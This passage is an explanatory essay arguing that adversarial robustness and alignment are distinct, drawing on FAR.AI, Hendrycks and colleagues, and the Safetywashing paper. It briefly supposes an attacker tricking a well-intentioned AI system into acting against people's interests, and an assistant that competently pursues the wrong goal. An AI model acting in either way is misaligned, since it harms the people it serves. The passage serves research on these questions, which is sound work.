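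Other evidence favours the missing penalty as an explanation for image classifiers' vulnerability to attack. Adding the penalty makes them much more robust, and a simple linear classifier has the same weakness even though nobody would say it has goals. An image classifier only turns a picture into a label. It doesn't plan or change its behaviour to bring about a result. Its mistakes on attacked pictures show that it learned a different rule from the one people wanted, which is a narrower finding than that it has a mistaken goal.

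A system can also be easy to fool and still have the right goals. FAR.AI itself writes that an aligned but exploitable system "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could repair its own weaknesses. Its main concern is that an exploitable helper could lead developers to train the wrong goals into another system. The essay also describes a well-intentioned system that an attacker tricks into acting against people's interests, a danger that better goals would not prevent.

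Hendrycks and colleagues also listed robustness, which includes resisting attackers and coping with rare events, separately from alignment, which they described as building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Solving one would not automatically solve the other, and they thought both needed much more research. They also wrote that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks.

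*Safetywashing* offers some evidence that measures of alignment and robustness can diverge. Scores on alignment benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability, while dynamic robustness was not. A model's alignment score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model resists attacks that adapt to it. This is only weak evidence about goals, because the paper mainly argues that many safety benchmarks measure general capability by accident. It also calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research and recommends relying on measurements instead.

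To find out whether a system has learned the wrong goal, researchers need to see what it does when it is competent and nobody is trying to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Robust accuracy can't detect that kind of error, because it measures only whether a classifier still labels a picture correctly after the picture has been changed.
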